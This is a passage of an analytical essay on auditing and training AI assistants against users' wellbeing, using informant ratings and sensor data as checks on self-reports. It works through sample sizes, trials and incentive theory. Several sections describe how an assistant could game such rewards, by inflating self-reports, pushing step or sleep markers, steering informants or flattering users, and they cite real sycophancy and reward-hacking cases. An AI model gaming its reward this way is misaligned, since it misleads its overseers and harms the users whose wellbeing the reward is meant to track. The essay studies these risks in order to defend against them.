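Honest users and careful informants disagree often enough to make one user's gap almost uninformative. Suppose a developer standardizes both ratings, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across users, and subtracts the informant's rating from the user's. With the correlation of 0.42 from the 2009 meta-analysis, the variance of this gap is

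1 + 1 − 2 × 0.42 = 1.16

The gap's standard deviation is the square root of 1.16, or about 1.08. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 35% of users will have a gap of more than one standard deviation of the original ratings in either direction, even without any exaggeration by the assistant.

If an assistant inflates a user's self-report by half a standard deviation, the gap between that report and the comparison measure shifts by less than half of its usual spread. A rule that flags unusually large gaps, and wrongly flags 5% of unaffected users, would catch only 12% of the inflated reports. If one user in ten has an inflated report, about four out of five flagged users will be unaffected.

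Adding more informants would help little. Averaging ratings from three informants, which also correlate at 0.42 with one another, reduces the standard deviation of the gap only from 1.08 to 0.96, because the random error in the user's own rating remains. Subtracting the gap measured before the user started using the assistant would also help, since some people always rate themselves higher than their friends do. But if the gaps before and after correlate at 0.7, the rule would catch only 15% of inflated reports instead of 12%. A friend's disagreement therefore gives a developer no good reason to correct or discard an individual user's rating.

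### Averages over a thousand users

In a randomized audit, most of these individual disagreements cancel out. With 1,000 users per arm, the smallest difference in the average gap that the audit can detect with 80% power is

(1.96 + 0.84) × 1.077 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 0.13

Here 1.077 is the unrounded standard deviation of the gap, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 comes from the required power of 80%, which means that a real difference of this size would give a significant result in four out of five such audits. A new model would produce this difference if it inflated every report by 0.13 standard deviations, or about a quarter of reports by half a standard deviation. The developer would learn that something had widened the average gap, but not which users' reports to doubt.

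A flat second source is evidence against a real gain only if a real gain would have raised it. If a model raises wellbeing by g standard deviations, a source with validity coefficient v should rise by g × v. The number of users needed in each arm is then about

n = 15.7 / (g × v)²

The table gives this number for three sizes of gain. A coefficient of 0.6 is close to the estimate for a single self-rating or informant rating, 0.4 is close to the estimate for distance traveled, and 0.2 is close to the estimate for phone data from young people.

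| Real gain in wellbeing | v = 0.6 | v = 0.4 | v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 174 | 392 | 1,570 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 1,090 | 2,450 | 9,810 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 4,360 | 9,810 | 39,200 |

With 1,000 users per arm and a coefficient of 0.2, an audit would miss a real gain of half a standard deviation about 40% of the time. A developer who saw no change in the phone data and took this as proof that the reports were inflated would reject a very good model.

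A real gain in wellbeing can widen the gap between self-reports and behavioral markers. Suppose wellbeing rises by half a standard deviation and nobody exaggerates. Self-reports with a coefficient of 0.6 rise by 0.30, while a phone marker with a coefficient of 0.2 rises by 0.10. The difference of 0.20 looks like exaggeration, and it would be statistically significant in about nine of ten audits of this size.

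Dividing each change by its source's validity coefficient removes this false alarm, since 0.30/0.6 and 0.10/0.2 both give 0.5. But it multiplies the marker's random error by five. The gain estimated from the phone data would then have a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.94, so it could be close to zero or very large.

These calculations assume that ratings vary equally in both arms, that users don't influence one another, and that the assistant affects the second source only through wellbeing. They also assume that a coefficient estimated by comparing people applies to change within one person, which is the least certain assumption. If friends' ratings respond to change only half as strongly as the coefficient of 0.6 implies, the audit needs about 700 users per arm instead of 174 to detect the half-point gain.

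In the trial of the personality app PEACH, participants who wanted to increase a trait reported 0.17 standard deviations more change than their observers did. An audit with 1,000 users per arm could detect a gap of that size but could not show its cause.

### An audit with informants and sensors

A workable audit would collect self-reports from everyone and a second source from a smaller group. Before assigning anyone to a model, the developer would ask users whether they could name an informant and would share data from a phone or watch. If users named informants only after weeks with the new model, those who liked it might be more willing to involve their friends, and the two arms would no longer be comparable.

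The developer would then randomly assign users to the old or the new model. It should keep members of one household on the same model, or exclude informants who use the assistant themselves. Otherwise a husband on the new model might rate his wife on the old one, and the new model's effect on him could bias his rating.

A separate app would ask the wellbeing questions on the same day of the week in both arms. Informants would give their own view of the user without knowing which model she had. Ratings after one, three and six months would show whether the informants' views come to match the user's self-reports over time.

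To interpret the results, the developer needs to know how much each measure shifts when someone's life really changes. It could learn this from users who start a job or recover from an illness during the audit, for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If their self-reports rise by 0.4 standard deviations and their friends' ratings by 0.25, a similar ratio in the audit's overall results would not be a concern. But friends can see a new job more easily than relief from worry, so the comparison works best for gains of a similar kind.

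The developer could also ask users how satisfied they are with something the assistant can't have changed, such as street noise. If that rating rises as much as life satisfaction, users are probably giving higher ratings to everything. This test isn't conclusive either, since a happier person may mind the noise less.

Suppose self-reports rise by 0.30 standard deviations more with the new model, while friends' ratings rise by only 0.02 more. With 1,000 informants per arm, the 95% interval for the friends' ratings runs from about −0.07 to 0.11. If friends' ratings normally rise about two thirds as much as self-reports, they should have risen by 0.20, which is outside that interval, so chance is a poor explanation for the shortfall. The self-reports may be inflated, or users may have improved in ways their friends can't see. The developer should delay the release and look for evidence that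 distinguishes between these explanations.

Testing several sources increases the risk of a false alarm, so the audit needs more people than a calculation for one source suggests. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planned for 380 people per arm to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The table gives only 174 per arm for the same difference, which a real half-point gain would produce when measured with a coefficient of 0.6. Their number is higher because they wanted at least 90% power and corrected for testing many outcomes.

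### What chatbot trials have measured so far

Several trials have randomized people between chatbots and followed their wellbeing, but they measured it with questionnaires. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. They combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. People who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower right after the conversation, but the groups didn't differ detectably two to three weeks later.

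About three quarters of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In both groups, people who said so also reported larger gains in wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues caution that the same people may be prone to report both, for example because they think the study expects it. Informants could have helped check whether people followed the advice, since a partner may know if someone really started running or talked to her boss.

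The trial also shows why a developer cannot tell from one user's decline whether advice caused it. In every condition, 6% to 8% of participants rose above the clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, or got reliably worse. People who had discussed hobbies got worse just as often as people who had discussed a personal problem.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk every weekday for four weeks to a model that the researchers had made warmer or colder by adjusting its internal activations. Compared with colder models, warmer ones improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. After a month, questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing showed no benefit. A system rewarded for mood after each conversation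 would have learned to be warm without improving these longer-term outcomes.

With about 1,000 people per arm, a simple comparison of final scores would have had a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues report a margin of 0.05 for their comparison of emotional with political conversations. Their margin is probably smaller in large part because they adjusted for each person's pre-trial score. An audit could gain precision by making the same adjustment.

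The researchers also checked self-reported attachment to the model against behavior. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had reported more sadness about the conversations ending (65.6 out of 100, against 35.9 among those who didn't), so the two measures agreed well across people. But reported sadness was 6 points higher for warm models than for cold ones, while the rate of goodbyes didn't differ significantly.

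Many people had also said goodbye to the coldest model, and 15.8% felt worse afterwards. A goodbye may express attachment, politeness or a wish for a kinder ending, so the result doesn't show that people exaggerated their sadness. But it shows that a behavioral marker validated across people can still not change with a self-report when the model changes. The task measured attachment, though, and the trial had no comparable check on wellbeing.

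In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 people to nine combinations of conversation topic and text or voice. Over four weeks, participants reported slightly less loneliness but also less contact with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. The researchers also logged time spent with ChatGPT and found that heavier users were lonelier at the end, but lonely people may use it more. They measured contact with other people by questionnaire rather than with audio recordings or phone data.

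Smaller benefits and null results come from questionnaires too. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with access to the Flourish app reported positive affect 0.33 standard deviations higher than a control group after six weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. A benefit like the one from Flourish would be worth checking with informants, because students who use a wellbeing app may expect to feel better.

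### A disagreement about time spent with AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports the trial that comes closest to a cross-check. Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked access to more than 30 of them. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and reported more contact with people, but general wellbeing didn't change detectably. The contact was self-reported, and participants knew what they had given up.

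Two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported spending less time with AI than the other group, by 0.43 standard deviations. Logs from participants who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference, but this doesn't establish that people exaggerated how much they had cut back. The reported p-value for time in the logs implies a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the logs are compatible with a reduction of 0.43 and with none. The logs also covered only ChatGPT, and people may have cut back on other assistants. Only 326 of the 442 participants who answered the follow-up shared their logs.

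The difference of 0.10 in loneliness also gives a rough idea of how large an audit might have to be. If it is real and informants' ratings are as valid as self-reports, informants' ratings should also differ by 0.10. Detecting that difference by comparing final ratings would take about 1,570 people per arm, while a phone marker one third as valid would need about 14,000 per arm. Adjusting for earlier ratings could reduce these numbers considerably, but a trial of 625 people would still be too small to confirm such an effect with most phone data.

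### Users without an informant or a watch

Random assignment protects an audit only if people drop out for similar reasons in both arms. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, and Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of those who began the conversations. Neither study detected a difference in retention between arms. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 76% of the two-week group answered the final survey, but only 66% of the one-day group did. Loneliness in that survey was again lower in the two-week group, this time by 0.16 standard deviations.

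In an extreme case, equalizing the response rates would mean removing the least lonely 14% of the two-week group's respondents. If loneliness follows a bell curve, this would raise the group's average loneliness by about 0.26 standard deviations, more than the reported effect. Real dropout is unlikely to be that selective, and the researchers adjusted for earlier loneliness, which limits the resulting bias.

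Longer studies lose more people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study of Character.AI users, surveyed 1,182 people and reached only 439 of them about a year later. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which models who returns and then adjusts the estimated outcomes for the kind of people who do. It works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not how they feel, such as the number of reminders they received. Without one, the result depends heavily on assumptions about the people who left.

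Adding informants increases the loss of data, because both the user and the informant must keep answering. In the exercise study by Chrystal and colleagues, 31% of participants had an informant who answered at both dates. At that rate, a developer who wants complete informant data for 1,000 users per arm would need to enroll about 3,250 per arm.

Users without an informant may also be the ones who most need checking. Someone with no close friends can't easily name an informant, and may also be the most likely to replace people with an assistant. Suppose a new model raises wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations among the 30% of users who have an informant and lowers it by 0.2 among the rest, for an average effect of −0.08. Informants would correctly report a gain in the users they know, but a developer who generalized from their reports to all users would release a model that makes most of them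 worse off.

A developer should report results separately for users with and without informants, and should not assume that self-reports are equally accurate in both groups. For isolated users, sleep and movement data, though weak, may be the only second source. The developer could lend watches to users who don't own one, since people who buy them may be richer or more interested in their health. A new watch might encourage people to walk more, but it would do so in both arms of a trial.

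## What happens when a check becomes part of the reward

An audit can only accept or reject a finished model. If friends' ratings or sleep records were part of the reward, they would shape the assistant throughout training, and inflated self-reports would be rewarded less from the start. But training would then also favor anything that makes the ratings or records look better, whether or not the user's life improves.

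### Three ways to combine two sources

Let ΔS be the change in a user's self-report and ΔI the change in an informant's rating on the same scale. The simplest design is a weighted sum:

R = (1 − w)ΔS + wΔI

Weighting the two ratings equally gives a reward of 1 instead of 2 for the woman whose rating rose from 5 to 7 while her partner's stayed at 6.

A developer could instead subtract a penalty for disagreement:

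R = ΔS − λ|ΔS − ΔI|

With λ = 0.5, the woman's case again gives 1. When the self-report rises more than the informant's rating, this formula reduces to a weighted sum with weight λ on the informant's rating. The two designs differ when the informant's rating rises more, because the reward is then (1 + λ)ΔS − λΔI, which falls as the informant's rating rises. If a husband noticed that his wife was doing better before she did, the assistant would lose reward. Applying the penalty only when the self-report rises more than the informant's rating avoids this.

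The strictest design rewards only improvement that appears in both the self-report and the informant report, so R is the smaller of ΔS and ΔI. It gives no reward in the woman's case or for any improvement that informants don't notice.

Noise makes this rule less strict than it looks. Suppose the assistant inflates self-reports by half a standard deviation, and the gap between the two changes has a standard deviation of 1.08, the same as the gap between ratings calculated earlier. The change in self-report would still be the smaller of the two for about 32% of users, and inflating their reports further would increase the reward. Averaged over all users, the rule would act much like a weighted sum with about a third of the weight on the self-report. A developer could make the rule strict again by comparing averages over large groups of users, but then it would be harder to tell which conversations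 had earned the reward.

### The economic case for adding a measure

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an employer who sees a worker's results but not the worker's effort. Because results depend partly on luck, tying pay to them exposes the worker to risk. Fixed pay avoids that risk but gives no incentive to work hard, so the best contract is a compromise.

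Holmstrom asks when a further signal improves that contract. Let x be the result, y the signal and a the effort. The signal is useless if the joint distribution of x and y can be split into two factors,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

because effort then appears only alongside the result, and someone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. In every other case the signal is informative, and a contract that uses it can make both sides better off.

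His example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also stop because of a part he doesn't control. If the employer can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when it was the part outside his control, and the employer can get the same effort at a lower cost.

When an assistant is rewarded on a user's self-reported wellbeing, a friend's rating is informative unless it only repeats what the self-report already reveals about the help the assistant gave. Under Holmstrom's result, even a very noisy rating has some value if it is informative and costs nothing to collect and use. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) describes this principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in its field. Taken literally, the principle implies that a developer should put friends' ratings,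 sleep and steps into the reward all at once.

The result assumes that pay can depend on the two measures in any way. Holmstrom notes that an informative signal may not help if the employer considers only simple contracts, such as linear ones, and a weighted sum of the two measures is linear. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that limits on pay can also make an informative signal worthless, because the payment can't adjust to it. Something similar could happen if a developer caps the reward to keep training stable. Once a large rise in the self-report has pushed the total well past the cap, a friend's doubts no longer change the reward.

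A more serious difference is that the repairman chooses only how hard to work and can't tamper with the evidence about which part failed. An assistant talks to the user every day, and the user talks to the informant, so the assistant could influence the informant's report.

### Learning from a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies systems whose observed reward can differ from the true reward. In one example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race.

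They first show that no agent can be sure of doing well if the corruption can take any form. For every possible world, there is another in which good and bad situations have swapped places and the corruption has changed to match. The agent observes the same rewards in both, so behavior that does well in one does badly in the other. A wellbeing reward has the same problem if nothing is known about how self-reports go wrong, because high ratings could come from users who are thriving or who only say they are.

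Trying to infer the true reward doesn't solve this on its own. Everitt and colleagues construct otherwise easy environments with only two corrupt situations, where an agent that reasons correctly about possible corruption can still settle in the wrong situation. With 100 situations that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 in true reward at every step.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns how good a situation is only while it is in it, so it has nothing to check an inflated reward against. Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent learn this from other sources. They prove that it can learn the true rewards if each situation is covered by one source known to be safe, or by more than 2q sources when at most q are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote is always right. If one source may be corrupt, the agent needs at least three.

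If at most one of two sources, a self-report and an informant's report, can be wrong, then both are right when they agree. When they disagree, the two reports alone don't show which to believe, but a third source could break the tie. A later questionnaire in an app separate from the conversation is also a kind of second source.

The proof assumes that honest sources agree exactly and that the number of corrupt ones has a fixed limit. Neither assumption holds here. Careful informants often disagree, and an assistant that persuades a user she is thriving can mislead her sister, her partner and her best friend through her. The theorem doesn't cover cases where all three informants are wrong in the same way.

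### When the assistant can do more than one thing

In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, the economist George Baker (1992) drops the assumption that workers choose only how hard to work. He shows that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective will generally give the wrong incentives, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. How well the contract works depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Baker also applies the model to the gaming of performance measures.

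In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) described measures by two properties, distortion and risk. Risk is mostly noise, and a large company can reduce it by averaging over many users. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the objective, and averaging doesn't reduce it. For example, a reward based on the average step count of a million users still rewards walking rather than wellbeing.

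Adding measures can in principle reduce distortion. *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* shows that an employer who combines enough informative measures can get workers to divide their effort correctly. This is the best contract only if the same combination also makes the evaluation as precise as possible. If a program scored each of an assistant's conversations for flattery, subtracting that score from the self-report could cancel the reward for flattery and leave only the reward for real help.

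Each new measure brings a new way to game it. For example, a model trained against the flattery score could learn flattery that the program doesn't recognize. If every measure can be gamed in its own way, changing the weights can't eliminate all gaming unless every weight is set to zero.

### A toy model of effort

A small model shows when a check helps even though it is part of the reward. An assistant divides its effort among real help (h), inflating the report (m) and inflating the check's score (b). The report equals h + m, and the check's score equals ch + b, where c is how strongly that score responds to real help.

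Each activity carries a penalty: h²/2 for help, m²/4 for inflation and b²/(2k) for pushing the check, so a larger k makes the check easier to push. These penalties stand for whatever limits a model's behavior, such as conversation length or the penalty developers usually impose for drifting far from the original model.

If the reward is the report alone, the assistant maximizes h + m − h²/2 − m²/4. It increases each activity until one more unit subtracts as much as it adds. This gives h = 1 and m = 2, so one third of the effort is real help.

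With weight w on the check, the same calculation gives

h = 1 − w + cw, m = 2(1 − w), b = kw

The table compares a marker that is easy to push (c = 0.2, k = 2) with an informant report that is hard to push (c = 0.6, k = 0.5). In the last two rows, the reward is either the self-report or the check divided by c, whichever is smaller. Dividing by c ensures that real help raises both equally.

| Reward | Real help (h) | Inflating the report (m) | Pushing the check (b) | Share of real help |
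|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report alone | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 33% |
| Half weight on the marker | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23% |
| Half weight on the informant | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 39% |
| Report and marker must both rise | 1.00 | 1.92 | 0.38 | 30% |
| Report and informant must both rise | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 43% |

Real help decreases in both half-weight rows because it affects the checks less than it affects the report. A developer could restore the original amount by multiplying the whole reward by a constant, which would increase all three activities without changing their shares.

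The check raises the share of real help only if inflation and pushing together stay below twice the amount of help, the ratio that the report alone produces:

2(1 − w) + kw < 2(1 − w + cw)

This simplifies to k < 2c. The informant passes because k is 0.5 and 2c is 1.2, while the marker fails because k is 2 and 2c is 0.4. The weight cancels out, so a check that fails does harm at any weight. Requiring both sources to rise leads to the same condition, so a stricter formula can't make a bad check helpful, though it does limit the damage here.

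The condition treats every unit of gaming as equally bad. If the harm grows with the square of each distortion, as the costs do, two small distortions do less harm than one large one, so even the poor marker should get some weight. For the same amount of real help, a weight of one sixth reduces the harm by about 4%, while a weight of one half increases it by 39%. This is closer to Holmstrom's conclusion that every informative signal has some use, but it leaves little room for error in choosing the weight.

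Validation can help a developer estimate c but not k, because nobody in the sample is trying to raise the marker. To estimate k, a developer could train a test model only to raise the marker, then measure how far the marker rises while other evidence stays flat. Testing this model on real people would expose them to a system built to manipulate them. Simulated users would avoid this problem but might not respond as people do.

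The model has so far assumed that inflating the report leaves the informant unaffected. Suppose each unit of inflation also raises the informant's rating by ρ, because the user repeats the rosy story to her friends. The condition becomes

k < 2(c − ρ)

For the informant in the table, the check stops helping once ρ exceeds 0.35. If ρ is 0.6, friends believe the story as readily as they notice real help, and giving the informant half the weight reduces the share of real help to 30%. So how much users repeat what an assistant tells them could matter more than how well their friends know them.

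### Who could game a check

None of the chatbot trials described above trained a model on informant reports or sensor data, so most of what follows is conjecture. The closest real case is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, where users' thumbs-up clicks may have contributed to sycophancy.

The assistant has the most opportunities to raise a marker without improving wellbeing. If recorded sleep counts toward the reward, it can remind users to put on the watch and lie still. The trial in Chennai showed that recorded sleep can rise without any detectable gain in wellbeing. If steps count, it can suggest keeping the phone in a pocket rather than a bag. Some conversations will happen to include such advice and earn slightly more reward, so training will make the advice more common even if the assistant has no plan to deceive.

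An assistant would have to influence informant reports less directly. It might ask, "Have you told your sister how well this week went?" This would often be sincere encouragement to stay in touch, but it also means the sister hears good news shortly before she fills in her questionnaire, and the assistant isn't similarly rewarded for suggesting that the user call her after a bad week. If users choose their informants while already talking to the assistant, it could also steer them toward an admiring friend instead of a skeptical brother.

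Users may have their own reasons to distort the data. If a provider offered a discount for sharing healthy step counts, someone could earn it by shaking their phone. A person who has grown fond of an assistant may also want it to score well. In a randomized audit, such behavior often affects both groups similarly, but in training it matters whether the assistant encourages it.

Informants can rate someone's wellbeing too high or too low. A friend may give a generous rating out of kindness, while a husband who resents the hours his wife spends with a chatbot may rate her wellbeing lower than he believes it is. Training on his ratings could teach the assistant to please him. It might keep conversations shorter, which could be good for her, or it might urge her to give in when the couple argues.

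The provider chooses the sources, the weights and the dates, and it profits from a product that appears to improve lives. *Multitasking at work*, a summary of research on performance pay, lists the choice of weights among the drawbacks of using several measures. With a wellbeing reward, the provider could also use that choice to make its product look better. For example, it could reduce the weight on friends' ratings after a disappointing month and call the change a technical correction.

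A promise to keep using a subjective source may also be fragile. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* analyzes firms that combine objective measures with a manager's judgment. Pay based on judgment isn't written into an explicit contract, so it depends on the firm keeping its promise. Subjective judgment can correct distortions in the objective measures, and the two can reinforce each other. But if the objective measures are nearly perfect, the promise fails because the firm loses too little by breaking it. By analogy, a developer might drop informants, who are slow and expensive to survey, as soon as its sensor data looked good enough.

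### Health apps that respond to behavior

Some health apps already use behavior to choose when to offer support. Researchers call this a just-in-time adaptive intervention. They often test it with a micro-randomized trial, in which they randomly decide, at many separate moments, whether to send a person a prompt, and then compare what happens next. Researchers used this design to test HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking.

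For a walking app that learns which prompts to send, the steps a person takes afterwards would be an obvious reward. This is less risky than using steps to reward a wellbeing assistant, because more walking is close to the app's purpose. But if the reward counts all steps after a prompt, the app can score well by prompting people who were about to leave the house anyway. Choosing at random when to prompt, and comparing steps after prompted and unprompted moments, removes that advantage.

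A more recent system estimates how people feel instead of counting their steps. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (*PULSE*, 2026) gave a language model eight tools for searching phone records, including one that compares a person's behavior today with their usual behavior. They tested it on 4,112 survey entries from 50 cancer survivors. For each entry, the model chose which records to inspect and predicted whether the person's positive and negative affect were high for them, whether they wanted to change how they felt, and whether they were available for support.

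The researchers report balanced accuracy, which averages the model's success on "yes" and "no" cases, so guessing scores 50%. With phone records but no current diary entry, PULSE scored 60% for positive affect and 59% for negative affect. When it could also read the person's current diary entry, both scores rose to 72%. Accuracy for availability hardly changed, rising from 71% to 72%. Without the diary, a simpler version that received a fixed summary of the phone data scored only 50% and 51% for affect.

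Given these results, PULSE would be a poor check on self-reported wellbeing. Most of its above-chance accuracy on affect came from the diary, which is itself a self-report, and even without the current entry it had access to people's earlier answers. An assistant that shaped how users wrote about their day could raise PULSE's estimate directly. In the toy model, PULSE without the diary probably has a low c, and adding the diary probably raises both c and k.

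PULSE has not yet controlled any intervention, since Wang and colleagues applied it to data from a finished study. It also overestimated negative affect, predicting an average of about 6.2 when people had reported about 3.2. If this error varied with the assistant's style, it would distort a reward based on change. The time and computation required are another obstacle, since each prediction took 30 to 90 seconds and about 88,000 tokens (word fragments) of input.

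### Defenses and their costs

Hiding from the assistant which marker counts doesn't prevent it from learning to game the check. If advice about wearing the watch earns more reward, training will reinforce that advice whether or not the assistant knows why it is rewarded. Secrecy works better against users and informants, who can't easily game a measure they don't know about, but it also prevents them from giving informed consent to the measure.

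Rotating the checks has a similar weakness. A developer might reward recorded sleep one month and a friend's rating the next. If the assistant can't tell which check is active, its expected reward is the average of the two, so rotation creates the same incentives as a weighted sum. If it can tell, it can focus on raising whichever measure counts that month. The developer also still has to collect data from every source often enough to use it.

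Checking only some users saves money. Holmstrom points out that an employer can investigate at random, or only after a bad result, and still gain from the information. When the concern is inflated reports, good results are the suspicious ones, so a developer would contact friends when a user's rating rises unusually fast. The people whose lives had really improved would then be checked most often. Random selection avoids this, but if the developer asks one friend in ten and multiplies each answer by ten, the noise grows too. Holmstrom also notes that a very small chance of inspection can be enough, but only when inspection reveals effort exactly and the penalties are high. A friend's rating is too uncertain to justify a high penalty.

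Developers can make informants harder to influence by having users name several people before they first open the assistant, and choosing among them at random each time. This prevents the assistant from influencing who answers, but not what the user tells them. It also excludes users who can name only one person or none.

Waiting longer before asking users about their wellbeing gives temporary relief time to fade. But after six months, the developer may already have replaced the model that had the conversations, and so much else will have happened to each user that the reward for any one conversation will be very noisy.

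Another approach is to optimize less. Everitt and colleagues study quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random among options that score well instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This protects against corruption if good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones, since a random choice will then usually be good, but the agent also passes up the best real option. It is uncertain whether this condition holds for an assistant, because a reply can be helpful and flattering at once. In the toy model, weakening the reward reduces help and gaming in the same proportion, so the share of real help doesn't change.

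A developer with several sources to check self-reports against can use one in the reward and keep the others out of training for an audit. For example, if each user has two informants, one informant's rating could count toward the reward while the other's is kept for the audit. This doubles the number of informants to recruit, and both may have heard the same story from the user.

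## Privacy of users and of the people around them

A developer who uses one friend's ratings in training and another's for the audit has to collect data from two extra people for every user. Collecting sensor data doesn't require informants, but a phone that records its owner also records people she lives with, calls or sits next to. Many of them have never used the assistant, and her consent doesn't cover them.

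### What each source gives away

The table assumes that the company collects the data in the form researchers usually do.

| Source | What the company collects | Who can see it | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A few answers, repeated over months | The provider, and anyone who can open the user's phone | Depression, a breakup, trouble at work |
| Informant report | Both people's names, contact details, dated ratings | The provider and the informant | The state of the relationship |
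| Sleep and activity | Bedtimes, steps, often heart rate | The watch's maker and every app the user connects | Illness, pregnancy, drinking, a new baby |
| Location | Coordinates every few seconds or minutes | The sensing app's maker and the provider | Visits to a clinic, church or lover |
| Calls and messages | Numbers, times, lengths | The phone company, the sensing app's maker and the provider | Who the user's friends are, calls to a lawyer or helpline |
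| Audio | Short clips throughout the day | Whoever codes the clips | The words of anyone within earshot |
| Face video | Short clips from the front camera | Whoever analyzes the clips | The room and other people in it |

A home address and a workplace together are often enough to identify someone, even after names are removed. Combining two users' records reveals more. For example, if two phones are at the same address every night and then no longer are, the company may learn that a couple has separated before they have told their parents.

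Assistants already take in data about people who don't use them. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), a plugin for the Mac app can read and search a user's text conversations, including the other person's messages. When someone imports their contacts, OpenAI also processes hashed phone numbers of people who have never used its services. Hashing turns a number into a fixed scrambled code, but anyone can reverse a plain hash by computing the codes of all possible phone numbers. Google (2026) warns that its Gemini apps may start listening by accident and that, depending on the user's settings, it may use what they pick up to improve its models. This could include a visitor's voice.

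### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, which began rolling out in May, that lets an adult user name one other adult, such as a friend or relative, as her contact. The contact has a week to accept. If automated systems later detect that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her contact and encourages her to reach out to him herself. Trained reviewers then look at the case, within an hour if possible, and may send the contact a short message that gives the general reason and asks him to check in, but includes nothing she wrote.

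Information flows only toward the contact. OpenAI doesn't ask him how the user has been doing, so the feature can't serve as a cross-check.

Few people may know about the ChatGPT feature. NPR reported in September that several users, including one who opened an account for the test, had never seen it mentioned. OpenAI described "good adoption" but gave no numbers. A suicide prevention researcher told NPR that the company should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. The option of involving informants would likewise ideally be offered to all users in advance.

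Parents of teenage users can receive similar alerts, but these may be unreliable. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations* (2026) describes a test in which the watchdog Common Sense Media used more than a dozen teen accounts to talk with ChatGPT for up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Only a handful of alerts reached the parent accounts. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active.

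A developer shouldn't use the same person as both trusted contact and informant. An alert would probably lower that person's next rating of the user's wellbeing, and months without one might raise it. Either way, the rating would partly reflect what the user had told the assistant, which is the information the rating is supposed to check.

### What informants agree to

An informant discloses more than a trusted contact does. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the company keeps the name and contact details of a contact who doesn't use its services, along with a record of how they responded to the invitation. An informant would also provide a series of opinions about someone close to them, and these would reveal things about the informant too. For example, a husband who reports that his wife has seemed unhappy at home since spring is also telling the company about his marriage.

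The developer needs consent from both the user and the informant. The user has to agree to be rated by this particular person, and the informant has to agree to give ratings after learning how the company will use them. From the request alone, the informant learns that the user turns to an assistant for help with their life and that its developer is assessing how they are doing. OpenAI advises users to talk to a trusted contact before inviting them, and a developer could require the same for informants. The developer should also survey all informants on fixed dates, because if it emailed them only when a user's rating had jumped, the email would reveal the jump.

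Regular ratings could strain the relationship between the user and the person rating her. A friend who has to rate her every month may start watching her for signs of trouble, and she may start acting cheerful around him. If she learns that he gave her life a 4 when she gave it an 8, she may feel betrayed or judged. Keeping his answers from her would prevent that and make it easier for him to be honest.

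A company in the European Union can't promise complete secrecy to a friend who rates a user's wellbeing. In the Nowak case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam are personal data about both the candidate and the examiner. The same reasoning should apply to the friend's rating, so the user could request a copy, and the company could withhold it only to the extent that disclosure would harm the friend's rights. The company could avoid this conflict by deleting individual ratings as soon as it has calculated the group averages.

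Informants may also assume that someone will act on a very low rating. If a sister rates the user's life 1 out of 10 because she fears for the user's safety, and the company only looks at averages, nobody will respond. The company should state clearly on the form that nobody reviews individual ratings, and tell informants whom to call in an emergency.

Cross-checking with an informant can put a user in danger if her partner is controlling or violent. He may insist on being her informant, and she may not be able to refuse safely. He would learn from the invitation that she confides in an assistant, and he may demand to read the conversations, in which she may have talked about leaving him. He could also give low ratings in the months when she sees her family. If those ratings counted toward the reward, the assistant would receive a lower reward for having encouraged her to see them.

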